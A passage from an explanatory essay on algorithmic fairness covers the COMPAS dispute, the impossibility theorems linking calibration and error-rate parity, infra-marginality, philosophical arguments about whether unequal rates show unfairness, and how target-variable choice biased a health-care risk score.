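| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
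| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk defendants with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that the score was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have a low-risk score.

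Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique, arguing that the score satisfied predictive parity and that ProPublica had neglected the difference in base rates. The last row of the table roughly supports the company on predictive parity, since Black and white defendants with higher-risk scores had a new arrest at about the same rate. The gap was larger among defendants rated low risk, where 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants had a new arrest.

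Northpointe also objected that combining medium and high scores inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that the company's user guide says both categories attract more attention from supervision agencies. When the reporters counted only high scores, the racial gap grew, and Black defendants with no new crime were three times as likely as white ones to be scored high.

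*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in the construction of ProPublica's dataset had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the base rates and predictive values in the table, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates at the centre of ProPublica's complaint.

### Why the error rates had to differ

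Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the same 6,150 defendants to show that the two sides' findings were connected. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of positive predictions that turn out to be correct. In a group of n people, there are

- n × p × (1 − FNR) true positives, and
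- n × (1 − p) × FPR false positives.

By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Therefore

(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This formula follows from the definitions of the rates and holds for any yes-or-no prediction with at least one true positive. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only the first factor can differ, so unequal base rates produce unequal false positive rates unless PPV is 1, meaning there are no false positives.

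In the loan example, 60 of 100 applicants in group A would repay, compared with 30 of 100 in group B. Suppose the bank requires predictive parity, with 6/7 of approved borrowers repaying in each group, and also approves 80% of the applicants in each group who would repay. In A it then approves 48 applicants who would repay and 8 who would default. In B it approves 24 who would repay and 4 who would default. The false positive rates are 8/40, or 20%, in A and 4/70, or 5.7%, in B. An applicant who would default is therefore three and a half times as likely to get a loan in A as in B, even though the groups match on the other two metrics.

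For the Broward defendants, the odds of a new arrest, p/(1 − p), were 1.06 in the Black group and 0.65 in the white group. With equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, the Black false positive rate would therefore have to be 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9. The base rates made some imbalance unavoidable, but they did not alone determine its size. COMPAS also identified a larger share of rearrested defendants in the Black group than in the white group, which raised the Black false positive rate further.

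Longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap either. Chouldechova found that among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The odds were still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

These differences matter when a score leads to punishment. If a higher-risk score added twelve months to a sentence, the error rates in the table would mean that, among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants. Among defendants with a new arrest, Black defendants would also serve longer on average, but the difference would be slightly smaller.

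A court can equalise any two of the three quantities and let the third vary. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level, while holding predictive value at 59%, would raise their false negative rate to about 70%. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to equalise both error rates and give up predictive parity, for instance by using a different threshold for each race.

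ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* describes her attempt to do this with the Broward data. Predictive value stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. The white results did not change, so matching them meant missing nearly half of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, up from 28%. A Black defendant would also need a higher score than a white one to count as higher risk, and separate standards of this kind are suspect under discrimination law.

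### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They combined calibration within groups with two further conditions:

- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.
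- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions carry the idea of equal error rates over to scores. The theorem states that a score can satisfy all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The proof needs little more than averages:

1. Take ten people in one group who all score 0.7. Their scores add up to 7, and by calibration seven of them have the outcome. The same reasoning applies at every score, so a group's scores add up to its number of positives. Its average score is therefore its base rate, p.
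2. Let x be the average score of negatives and y the average score of positives. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups.
3. A group's average score is also (1 − p)x + py. Setting this equal to p gives (1 − p)x = p(1 − y), which is the equation of a line.
4. In the loan example, the line for group A is x = 1.5(1 − y) and the line for group B is x = 0.43(1 − y). Lines with different base rates meet only at y = 1 and x = 0.
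5. Scores cannot go above 1 or below 0. An average of 1 for positives means that every positive scored 1, and an average of 0 for negatives means that every negative scored 0. The score is never wrong.

If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and many pairs of x and y are solutions. The simplest solution gives everyone the base rate as their score, which satisfies all three fairness conditions but is useless for telling people apart.

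Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. A score that comes close to satisfying all three conditions must either come close to perfect prediction or apply to groups with nearly equal base rates. For a calibrated score, subtracting one group's equation from the other's shows how large the imbalance must be. If x and y can now differ between groups,

(1 − p_A)(x_A − x_B) + p_A(y_A − y_B) = (p_A − p_B) × (1 − (y_B − x_B)).

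The left side is a weighted average of the two imbalances. The right side is the difference in base rates multiplied by one minus the gap between the average scores of positives and negatives in group B. Broward's recorded base rates differ by 12 points. If a calibrated score put white defendants with a new arrest only 0.2 above those without one on average, the weighted imbalance would be 0.12 × 0.8, or almost 0.10. With a gap of 0.6, it would be under 0.05. Better prediction therefore reduces the conflict. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) extends this kind of accounting to scores that are not perfectly calibrated and shows how total unfairness depends on accuracy. It also gives an example in which calibration and balance hold together without perfect prediction, but the outcome in that example is a quantity that can take more than two values.

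Demographic parity conflicts with both sides' metrics. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so the averages differ when the base rates do. If the balance conditions hold instead, the averages can match only when x equals y, which means that positives and negatives have the same average score. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) generalises this to the three families of metrics, independence, separation and sufficiency. When base rates differ, no two of them can both hold exactly unless the score is uninformative or perfect.

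Smola and Smola also calculate a minimum for the gaps between groups, which depends on how informative the decisions are. For a yes-or-no decision, the total gap is the gap in approval rates plus the larger of the two error-rate gaps. It must be at least the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, multiplied by the difference in base rates. The earlier loan model approves 80% of good payers and 20% of bad payers in both groups, so the minimum is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 points. Its error rates are equal across the groups, and its approval rates differ by exactly 18 points. A bank that wants a smaller total gap has to make decisions that are less informative about repayment in at least one group.

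### What follows from the theorem

When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a gap in some metric is inevitable. ProPublica's headline went further by calling bias inevitable, although the two sides disagreed about which gaps amount to bias. A court can choose to equalise error rates or to calibrate scores so that they mean the same risk in each group, but the theorem rules out doing both exactly. The theorem does not cover fairness between individuals or causal definitions of fairness.

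Kleinberg and colleagues made no assumption about how risk scores are produced, and they note that their result applies equally to human decision-makers. It is therefore not an argument for replacing the scores with judges. A judge who detains people on instinct also has a false positive rate, a false negative rate and a predictive value for each group, and Chouldechova's identity links them in the same way. Choosing between judge and machine requires evidence of how each performs. Chouldechova warned against abandoning data-driven tools because of bad headlines, citing research in which such tools tended to be more accurate than professional judgement.

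The theorem also does not establish which metric is preferable, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly declined to recommend one. Nathan Srebro, who helped develop equalized odds, told ProPublica that without equal error rates one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. The opposing argument is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone.

Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, describe the choice from the point of view of the people being judged. Under certain assumptions about what people want, equal error rates mean that nobody awaiting a decision would rather belong to the other group, while predictive parity means the same for people who have already received a decision. Both are reasonable to want, and the theorem gives no reason to rank one above the other.

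### Allowing small differences

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when metrics may differ between groups by a few points, as auditors usually allow. They counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value that stay within a given margin. With no margin, they found combinations only when base rates were equal. With a five-point margin, they found many when base rates differed by less than 20 points, and they say differences of 10 to 15 points are common. They found more combinations with base rates near 50% and with better predictions.

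They also derived a formula for a simpler version, with overall accuracy in place of predictive value. If the margin is m and the difference in base rates is g, and g is at least 2m, the feasible share of all possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates is

4m/g − 4m²/g².

For a five-point margin and a 20-point difference in base rates, the figure is 75%. This counts many systems that nobody would want, such as one that is wrong about 90% of people in both groups.

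Bell and colleagues then used five real datasets, covering school exams, loans, diabetes and census records. They looked for lists of people to select that kept all three metrics within a small margin when 30% of the selections were wrong. Of 32 combinations of an outcome and a protected trait, only three had no list size that worked. One of the three was a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. The base rates for travel time in the census data differed even more between racial groups, by 21 points, but they were closer to 50%, and lists containing 5% to 55% of the people worked.

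This evidence is limited because the search program had everyone's real outcomes when it built the lists. The search proved that suitable lists exist, but a working system has to find one without those outcomes, and Bell and colleagues left open how to do that.

The Broward figures also show that a court could meet a margin by making the score less accurate for Black defendants than it needs to be. Suppose the court leaves the white results alone and allows a five-point difference on each metric. It could meet all three limits with a false positive rate of 28% and a false negative rate of 53% for Black defendants. The predictive values would then be 64% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. But both error rates would be five points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, even though Chouldechova's adjustment had already made them equal.

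*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) reviews other ways around the theorem. In 2021, Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar proposed requiring calibration only of the scores and equal error rates only of the decisions based on them. This can work if the data are good enough, but Chouldechova's identity still applies to the decisions, so they lose predictive parity when base rates differ. The 2026 paper assumes that people change their behaviour in response to the rule, and shows that a designer can then achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity. For an imperfect rule, the identity allows this only if the groups' base rates become equal. This result about a model does not show that any court could change behaviour so precisely.

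### What neither side questioned

ProPublica and Northpointe both treated a recorded new arrest as the outcome a fair score should predict, although an arrest is only a proxy for crime. Chouldechova acknowledged the problem and cited FBI figures showing that police had cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some defendants with no recorded new arrest had probably reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, the base rates and all the metrics in the dispute could be misleading.

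Both sides also assumed that courts would use predicted risk to decide whom to detain, which is what makes a false positive so serious. Chouldechova points out that federal courts use a different score, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to direct efforts at reducing risk, so a high score may bring help. If that score had the same error rates, critics might instead complain that too many white defendants miss out on support. Broward County officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used COMPAS in response to either the reporting or the research.

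## Whether unequal rates show that a system is unfair

ProPublica inferred bias from a gap in error rates. Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Among people with the same outcome, members of one group get the harmful decision more often.
2. Such a gap arises only if the system holds the groups to different standards.
3. Holding people to a different standard because of their group wrongs them.

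If all three premises are true, the system wrongs the members of that group. Broward County did have a gap, at least if a new arrest is an acceptable measure of reoffending. Most people accept that a double standard is normally wrong, although the legal scholar Aziz Huq has suggested using different risk thresholds for different races for less serious, non-violent crimes. The argument therefore depends on whether a gap can arise without a double standard.

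### One threshold, different error rates

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains how a system can apply the same standard to everyone and still produce unequal rates between groups. Suppose a bank has a model as accurate as its records allow, which sorts applicants into only two kinds, those with a 90% chance of repaying and those with a 40% chance. The bank accepts anyone with at least an 80% chance, the point at which a loan becomes profitable.

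| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 90% chance (accepted) | 80 | 40 |
| Applicants with a 40% chance (refused) | 20 | 60 |
| Accepted, repay | 72 | 36 |
| Accepted, default | 8 | 4 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 8 | 24 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 12 | 36 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

The bank gives the same answer to any two applicants with the same chance of repaying, whichever group they come from. But it turns away 40% of the applicants in group B who would repay, and only 10% of those in group A. This happens because more of group B's applicants look like poor risks on paper, and some people who look like poor risks would repay.

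Economists test whether a lender discriminates by looking at the margin, meaning the applicants who only just qualify. A bank that required an 80% chance of repayment from group A and 90% from group B would be discriminating against group B. Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so they also depend on how risk is spread within each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

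In a longer journal version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) applied the point to diabetes screening, where the person who takes the test also gets the benefit. If c is the burden of a test in money and inconvenience, and b is the benefit of early treatment to someone with the disease, testing a person with risk r is worthwhile when r × b exceeds c. The right threshold is therefore c/b for everyone. Using survey data on about 15,000 American adults, they estimated each person's risk and applied a threshold of 1.5% that medical researchers had proposed. This threshold selects 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans for testing, including 79% and 67% of those without diabetes.

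To screen 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a test they needed, and some white Americans would take one that was not worth having. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also proved that, for almost every set of risk distributions, the best single threshold violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. The exceptions are coincidences that a tiny change in either group's risks would eliminate.

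This defence of a single threshold holds only if the risk estimates are accurate, mistakes are about equally harmful for everyone, and the institution can accept everyone who qualifies. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that any of these conditions can fail, for example when a lender has too little capital for all its qualified applicants. Accuracy is also relative to the records the bank keeps. If it looked at rent payments, it might be able to identify the 24 good payers it refuses in B.

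Hardt, Price and Srebro had hoped that requiring equal error rates would push institutions to collect such information. In Broward County, however, poorer information about one group does not seem to explain the gap. Corbett-Davies and Goel built a model to predict rearrest for violent crime and tested it on randomly chosen pairs of defendants of the same race, one who was rearrested and one who was not. The model gave the rearrested defendant a higher risk in 76% of Black pairs and 75% of white pairs, although the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants.

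### Coins and people

A defender of parity could drop the claim about double standards and hold that a gap is wrong in itself. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) gives a counterexample. Each of forty people receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then assigned at random to one of two rooms. A program reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. In the table, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

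| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Land heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Share of predicted heads that land heads | 75% | 60% |

The program ignores the rooms, and no other method could predict better, so Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair. The rates differ because room A contains clear cases and room B contains close ones, not because of the unequal base rates that drive the impossibility theorems. Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria from the literature, and the program violates all but calibration within groups, which it satisfies because a label of 0.6 means the same in either room.

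Hedden concludes only that equality in the other ten statistics is not necessary for fair prediction, and one counterexample, however artificial, is enough to establish that. A fair prediction can still contribute to an unfair decision or worsen an unjust society. In such cases, Hedden would often rather change something other than the predictor. For instance, a city that worries about how a congestion charge affects poor drivers can keep the charge and cut their income tax.

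People are not assigned to races at random, as they are to rooms in Hedden's example. Hedden agrees that race, unlike a room, has been a basis of oppression and affects the features used to make a prediction. The example is also very unlikely, since random assignment would divide these forty people this way about once in 138 billion attempts. Hedden's argument requires only that such a division be possible, but someone who finds a large gap between real groups has good reason to look for a cause other than chance.

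In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a more direct reply, written with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a bank predicts what an applicant will do from what similar people did. The four argue that this difference matters morally, so fairness may require parity between groups in predictions about people even if it does not for coins.

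A second version of the example in Hedden's paper weakens this reply. It starts from any calibrated prediction of real behaviour, such as loan default, and only the assignment of people to rooms is random. The rates can again differ between rooms even though no one suffers because of their room. To defend parity, a critic also has to explain why it matters that the groups are races or sexes.

### Unequal errors as grounds for suspicion

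*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) offers such an explanation, beginning with a distinction between belief and action. The predictive value of a score helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, but what the judge should do also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful award of damages.

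Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing one terrorist, while a criminal court accepts many wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction. A system would plainly discriminate if it applied the airport's standard to Black people and the court's standard to white people. In ProPublica's figures, the ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, which looks like a milder case of the same discrimination.

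Hellman concedes that this appearance is misleading. Error rates cover everyone in a group, and the evidence against some people is stronger than against others. In the loan table above, the ratio is 4 in group A and 0.25 in group B, even though the bank weighs a default against a lost customer the same way for both. For Hellman, an unequal ratio is a reason to suspect unfairness but not proof of it.

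Unequal rates can raise the suspicion that the records are wrong. Arrest statistics reflect where police look as well as who commits crimes, and Hellman thinks a large gap justifies spending more to check and improve them. Unequal rates can also raise the suspicion that decisions based on accurate records extend an earlier injustice, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. Suppose prisoners who were abused as children reoffend more often. A parole board that counts the abuse against them may predict correctly, but it makes them suffer again for a wrong that someone else did to them.

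Neither suspicion arises for Hedden's rooms, but both are reasonable for racial groups in the United States, given how the police, schools and employers have treated them. The coin case and infra-marginality therefore don't refute Hellman's version of the argument, but its conclusion is weaker than ProPublica's. It holds that unequal rates justify an investigation but can't establish a wrong without one.

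### How parity can hurt the people it is meant to help

An institution might skip the investigation and close the gap. In the loan table, the bank could raise B's true positive rate from 60% to 90% by lending to 45 of the 60 people with a 40% chance of repaying. Eighteen of them would repay and 27 would default.

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Lydia Liu and colleagues modelled what happens to borrowers after they receive a loan. Repaying raises a borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. Suppose a repayment adds 50 points and a default subtracts 100. If the bank lends only to B's 40 strong applicants, the average score of the group's 100 members rises by 14 points. If it also makes the 45 extra loans, the average ends up 4 points lower than before any lending. Liu and colleagues showed that a parity constraint can cause this kind of harm even where a lender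 that only maximised profit would not.

A parity constraint can also help. With the same numbers, a loan raises a borrower's score on average if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds, but the bank won't lend below 80%. If B's next-best applicants had a 75% chance of repaying, each extra loan would raise the borrower's score by 12.5 points on average. Whether the constraint helps therefore depends on how likely the applicants just below the threshold are to repay, which the error rates don't show. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper on fairness in working systems, cites Liu's paper among others that found harm from such constraints. It asks institutions to set out the costs and benefits of their decisions and who bears them.

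Corbett-Davies and Goel found a similar problem with detention. They supposed that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which puts the threshold at a 25% risk. By that standard, the best way to equalise false positive rates in Broward County would be to set the threshold at 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (Their text reverses the two figures, but their discussion only makes sense this way round.) The court would then jail white defendants with risks between 17% and 25%, and release Black defendants with risks between 25% and 31%. Because most violent crime takes place within communities, many of the additional victims would be Black.

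But the released defendants would gain, so whether the policy harms "the group" depends on which members one counts. Hellman thinks the relevant comparison is between the Black and white people the system scores. On that view, greater safety for other Black people does not answer a Black defendant's complaint of unfair treatment.

Institutions can also close a gap by making their predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel pooled low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave everyone in a pool its average risk. This moved more and more of them below the detention threshold, and those still above it were no longer the most dangerous. The false positive rate for Black defendants fell to the white level only when the model's accuracy at ranking them by risk had dropped from 76% to 57%, where random guessing would score 50%.

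Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, measured this kind of damage as the share of people whose decision differs from the one a single threshold would give them. In the loan example, the 45 extra loans make that share 45 out of 200, or 22.5%. On both simulated and real data, the share rose as they put more weight on parity. Nobody knows people's true risks in the real data, so they used a model's estimates. They also warn that trying to equalise false positive rates can raise them for both groups.

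Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell use the term "levelling down" for equality that makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Suppose a cancer test finds 90% of tumours in men and 70% in women. A hospital could equalise the true positive rates by missing more tumours in men. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises methods based only on the gap between groups, and argues for raising performance for the worse-off group.

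A gap can shrink while a group's treatment gets worse. Suppose a court detains 40 of 100 Black defendants who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. Police then begin arresting Black people for minor drug offences. They arrest 100 people, none of whom would reoffend, and the court releases them all. The false positive rate falls to 20% (40 of 200), although the original 40 are still in jail. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a similar case to argue that the rate is a poor guide to a group's welfare.

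### What calibration can hide

Hedden's example does not count against calibration within groups, and a failure of calibration can reveal a real double standard. COMPAS does not take sex into account. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that about 55% of women with a score of 7 in Broward County reoffended, compared with 65% of men. A court that applies one cut-off to everyone therefore holds women to a stricter standard of risk than men. A model that includes sex can correct this, but it no longer ignores a protected trait. Hedden would be inclined to accept that in order to keep calibration.

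A calibrated score can also conceal discrimination. Redlining was the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, often because Black people lived there. Suppose everyone in group B lives in one district, where their neighbours from group A repay at the same rate, 60%. The bank scores people by district alone, ignoring income and credit history. Everyone in the district gets 0.6, which is correct on average for both groups, so the score is calibrated there. With a threshold of 0.8, the bank refuses everyone in B, including the 40 people who have a 90% chance of repaying.

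If the bank gains 1,000 on each repaid loan and loses 4,000 on each default, it gives up a profit of 20,000 by refusing those 40. Economists treat this as evidence of discrimination, since a lender that cared only about profit would have used the information. But an institution can produce the same effect through ignorance rather than prejudice. Using the diabetes data, Corbett-Davies and colleagues considered what would happen if the training records of Asian patients' age and body mass index were inaccurate. The risk estimates moved towards the average, and 97% of Asian patients crossed the screening threshold instead of 81%. The score was still calibrated. An auditor who sees only scores and outcomes cannot detect either problem, and has to ask what information the institution could have used.

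### Metrics as diagnostics

Barocas and colleagues conclude that parity metrics can help people notice problems but are not suitable targets for engineers to optimise. Error rates broken down by group show who is most affected by a system's mistakes. If better data cannot close a gap, the institution should ask whether it ought to be using predictions at all. This use of the metrics fits the evidence above because it does not treat a gap as proof of unfairness or require anyone to close it regardless of the consequences.

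Judging whether unequal rates make a system unfair requires a standard for deciding when a gap is wrong, and Barocas and colleagues find only loose connections between parity metrics and moral principles.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues would judge a system by its consequences. They simulated a college with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them, and tested five causal definitions of fairness as constraints on admissions. Under each one, the college could have admitted a class that was both more diverse and better prepared by dropping the constraint. This is a strong objection to those definitions, because everyone on the imagined admissions committee wants more diversity and better preparation. But the committee's members disagree about how much preparation to give up for more diversity, and the simulation does not settle that question.

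Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race, sex or similar trait. To apply this principle, someone has to decide which features those are. The bank in the loan table is fair if a low chance of repaying, judged on the available evidence, justifies a refusal. It is unfair if only actual default justifies one, because a good payer has a 90% chance of a loan in group A and 60% in group B.

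## The target variable: what the system is told to predict

Both ways of judging the bank treat repayment as the outcome that matters. The bank chose that outcome when it picked its target variable, before it trained any model. The choice seems obvious for a lender, but the lender still has to decide how many missed payments count as a default. The choice is much less obvious for an employer who wants to "find good employees", because no company keeps a record of which employees are good.

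Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how an aim becomes a number that a model can predict. An employer may want personable sales staff but have no way to measure personality. It has sales records, so it defines a good employee as one who sells a lot and trains a model to predict each applicant's sales. Researchers call this step problem formulation. They call the recorded outcome of each past case its label, which in this example is a past employee's sales.

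Suppose half the applicants in each group are good at selling, but the company gives staff from group B the poorer sales districts. A model predicts without error who will reach the sales target, and the company hires those people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Good at selling | 50 | 50 |
| Good at selling and would reach the sales target | 40 | 20 |
| Others who would reach the sales target | 0 | 0 |
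| Hired | 40 | 20 |
| Share hired of those who would reach the target | 100% | 100% |
| Share hired of those good at selling | 80% | 40% |

With sales as the target variable, the model satisfies equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration within groups. Yet a good salesperson from B is half as likely to get the job as one from A. Testing the model on new records would not expose the problem, because those records would also contain sales. The model does fail demographic parity, which does not use the target variable, because it selects twice as many people from A. But the same gap would appear if B had fewer good salespeople, so an auditor could not conclude from it that sales were the wrong target.

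### How a car-loan project changed its question

To see how companies choose targets in practice, one of the two researchers worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company. They conducted more than 50 interviews and wrote over 400 pages of notes. Their paper follows a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan and sells these "leads" to car dealers. Managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The prediction problem then changed several times:

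1. Staff disagreed about what made a lead good, and settled on whether the dealer could arrange a loan for that person. Dealers have different rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them.
2. Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and they had little reason to. The data scientists said they could not do the matching without those records.
3. The team turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. CarCorp had approximate scores for about a tenth of its leads and hoped to predict the rest.
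4. The scores came as ranges that differed between suppliers and overlapped. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the task became predicting who was above 500.
5. Many people fell in the range from 476 to 525, where the models did little better than a coin flip. Free tax data did not help. The team could not tell whether commercial credit data would help without buying it, and decided not to. Two months later the company halted the project.

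These changes affected borrowers. Matching would have given most people a chance of reaching some dealer, but it would have copied the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. A cut-off at 500 might have led dealers to consider people they used to overlook, but it would have excluded everyone who scored below 500, even though some dealers might have lent to them. Passi and Barocas think it is far from obvious which is fairer, because the answer depends on whether one cares more about access to credit or about correcting dealers' biases.

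The team never explicitly debated this. The missing dealer records and the price of outside data shaped the problem much more than anyone's ethical views did. One failed project is weak evidence about an industry, although the researchers saw similar dynamics in the company's other projects.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found much the same in interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and health care. The interviewees cared whether a target captured the intended concept, but they traded this off against how well they could predict it, how simple it was, what it cost and whether it would work elsewhere. They tended to be strict about accuracy but flexible about the concept. One went ahead with a project only if the model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one at least 70% of the time. Another proposed predicting whether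 university applicants would get a grade average above 3.0, partly because other teams had used that target. The researchers recruited the fifteen through their own professional networks, so the interviews don't show how common this habit is.

Fairness researchers have not given this stage much attention either. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,000 papers and found that most effort went into adjusting the statistical model, while problem formulation was understudied.

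### A health score that was right about cost

The best-known case of a mistaken target comes from American health care. Health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to help decide who gets one. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

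Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained a widely used tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital, along with their later bills and medical records. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The tool did not use race. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its target variable was each patient's total medical cost in the following year.

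| Patients with equal scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost the next year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was fair on cost by the standard of calibration, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker, with worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

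The two results are consistent because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The average gap is $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of the patients had insurance, but poorer patients may struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work. Some Black patients also distrust doctors, and some doctors treat Black patients differently.

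A simple model shows why the score could not be fair on both counts. Let k be a group's average spending per chronic condition, so that a patient with H conditions costs kH. If the score is calibrated on cost, patients who score r cost r on average in both groups. Their average number of conditions is then

H = r / k.

If care costs $2,000 per condition for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients, a predicted cost of $8,000 corresponds to four conditions for a white patient and five for a Black patient. Equal scores correspond to equal numbers of conditions only when the cost per condition is the same for both groups. Predicting cost more accurately would not fix this, because the same cost reflects more illness in Black patients.

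Demographic parity would have been misleading too. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. They were therefore about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to qualify, and an auditor using the four-fifths rule would have concluded that the tool disadvantaged white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the bias with a simulation. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers got that figure by swapping patients whose health they already knew, not by retraining a model.

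They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method with different labels. Avoidable cost means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The last two columns give the share of all costs and of all active chronic conditions that belonged to the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions |
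|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick patients, as the programme was meant to do.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the original score. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised that share to 26.9%.

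The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a drop of 84%. They kept the same inputs and training method and added no parity constraint.

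### Checking a measure against the concept

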